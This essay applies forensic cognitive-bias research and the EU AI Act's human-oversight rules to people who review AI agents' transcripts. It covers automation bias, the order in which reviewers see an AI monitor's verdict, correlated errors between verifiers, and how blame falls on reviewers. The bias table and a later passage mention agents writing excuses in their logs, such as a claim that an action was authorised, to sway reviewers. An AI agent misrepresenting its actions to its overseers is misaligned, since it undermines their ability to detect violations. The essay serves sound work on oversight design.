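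In agent monitoring, a reviewer who recorded "no violation, 60% confident" could change that verdict after reading a line the AI cited, but withdrawing a verdict of "violation, 95% confident" would trigger a second reading. Dror and colleagues add that a large number of low-confidence judgments is itself a warning sign. In such cases, several examiners could judge the mark independently and reach a consensus before anyone sees the suspect's print. They argue for these limits on revision but do not test them, though they cite an FBI study in which an erroneous identification involved substantial revisions made after the examiner saw the suspect's print.

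They also sort the sources of bias into five levels. The table adds examples, including some from agent monitoring.

| Level | Forensic example | Equivalent in agent monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence itself | Handwriting whose words describe the crime | An agent's remark in its log that an action was authorised |
| Reference material | The suspect's fingerprint | The AI's verdict and the lines it cites |
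| Case information | News that the suspect confessed | The name of the team that built the agent |
| Expectations from experience | A habit of finding matches | Knowing that 98% of transcripts are clean |
| Organisation and culture | Pressure to help the police | A launch date that depends on the review |

Hiding the AI's verdict deals only with the second level. To limit case information, laboratories can use a case manager who knows the whole case and passes on only what the examiner needs. Removing team names from transcripts serves the same purpose. Neither method helps with the first level, because the reviewer has to read the log, including any excuses the agent wrote.

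In 2021 Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version of the procedure that covers forensic decisions involving no comparison with a suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should see only relevant information, beginning with the evidence itself. They then order the rest, starting with what is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A forensic pathologist, for example, examines the body first. Someone reviewing a transcript might read the raw log, then the agent's permissions, then an engineer's account of what the agent was meant to do. The AI's verdict would come last because, although relevant, it is the item most likely to bias the reviewer.

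### Computer rankings and scores

Experiments on forensic examiners show why reference material should come late. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes one in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* (Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim) covers an earlier step, in which examiners decide whether a mark is clear enough to use. Examiners were more inclined to call a mark usable when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone.

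A computer's ranking can have a similar effect. Police databases compare a mark with stored fingerprints and return a list of candidates, most similar first. Researchers changed the order of 3,680 such lists and gave them to 23 examiners during their normal casework. Stewart and Kukucka report that examiners spent longer on whichever print appeared first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. This is strong evidence of automation bias, because the examiners were professionals who believed they were working on real cases, and the altered ranking contained no information.

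Stewart and Kukucka tested scores instead of rankings. They asked 149 members of the public to compare a photo of a robber with photos of three similar-looking people, each with a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated similarity to the robber at an average of 4.21 for the face with the score of 98, 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84.

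However, the scores did not affect whom participants identified. The 110 who picked somebody split 35%, 32% and 34% across the three scores. A second task replaced the scores with personal details, also assigned at random, and participants most often misidentified the person who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. Inattention may explain why the scores had no effect, since only 21 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read. All three scores were also high, so none ruled anybody out. The result is still a reason to record intermediate ratings, because a company that logged only the final choice would have found no influence.

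*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint unit that applies part of this research. Its examiners see a stored print only after finishing their analysis of the mark, and the software withholds names. The unit is also considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidate list, but wants more research on how this would affect results. Shuffling would discard the ranking, which is informative when the software is good, and examiners would spend more time on unlikely candidates.

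### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and some biometric identification. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

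Article 14 does not prescribe the order of human and AI judgments. A provider can satisfy the duty about automation bias with training and warnings while showing the AI's verdict first in every case. The article does not require the person to judge before seeing the AI's verdict, or anyone to store that earlier judgment. It does not forbid these measures either, so a company could use them as part of its evidence that its oversight is effective.

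The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. The system's logs must identify the people who verified the result.

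The article requires separate verification, but it does not say that the second person must be unaware of the first one's conclusion. Both people also start from a match that the AI has proposed, so the order is AI-first. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 4%, and the second check catches four-fifths of the first person's errors. If their errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both saw the same confidence score, both confirm 12%, and the second check catches two-fifths. A company that wants the larger benefit has to hide the score and the first verdict on its own initiative.

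Under the 2024 text of the Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, including biometric identification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to no later than 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the amended text for the date that applies to them. Reviewing only its own coding agents' transcripts may not put a company's use of AI on the high-risk list, but using AI to monitor employees' behaviour can.

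### When the log becomes evidence

A stored disagreement can count against a reviewer who dismissed the AI's flag, because if the transcript turns out to contain a violation, the log shows that the reviewer had a warning. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had found the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI raised false alarms.

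Reviewers who expect such treatment have a reason to agree with the AI. A reviewer who always agreed would correct none of the AI's errors, yet the log would show a person's name on each verdict. Recording disagreements could therefore undermine the independence that the company wants to measure.

Judging first may also protect the reviewer. In a follow-up experiment by the same group, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than towards one who had read it only with the result available. The radiologist missed the abnormality in both cases, so the jurors seem to have given credit for the extra care. The jurors read written scenarios, without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation, and a real court might weigh the evidence differently.

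The company can also make its records fairer by putting single mistakes in context. If errors are independent, the reviewer in the running example, who doesn't see the AI's flags, clears about 502 flagged transcripts a week, and 36 of those contain a violation. A competent reviewer who overrules a flag will therefore be wrong about one time in 14, so one such mistake is not a sign of negligence. The company could record the AI's false-alarm rate beside each disagreement in the log, and managers could judge reviewers on seeded cases instead of on a mistake that led to an incident. Even if the company promises not to discipline people for honest disagreements, a court could still ask for the log.

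### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving automated systems. Her 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A reviewer with 14.4 seconds per transcript is in the operator's position, because the reviewer signs each verdict but nobody could find most violations in that time.

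The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes the opposite danger, a "responsibility gap" in which heavy reliance on AI agents leaves nobody clearly responsible for harm. Requiring a signature formally assigns responsibility, but if the person signing has no real power, it makes them a crumple zone. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues concluded from their trial that a signature has become weaker evidence of independent judgment. They recommend that teams decide which decisions need a person's own judgment and set aside time for them.

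The AI Act addresses part of Elish's objection by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a pipeline, this means enough time to read the transcript, access to the raw log and the power to suspend an agent without a manager's approval. A reviewer who lacks these should not be held responsible for the verdict.

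A stored first verdict could still make the crumple zone worse, because it ties a precise, timestamped mistake to one employee. The remedy is to also log how many transcripts were in the reviewer's queue, how long the reviewer had for each, what the screen displayed, which version of the AI ran and who approved the procedure. An investigator can then trace a failure to a manager who allowed 14 seconds per case. If a formula or a tie-breaker overrules a reviewer who flagged a violation, the first verdict proves that the reviewer opposed the decision.
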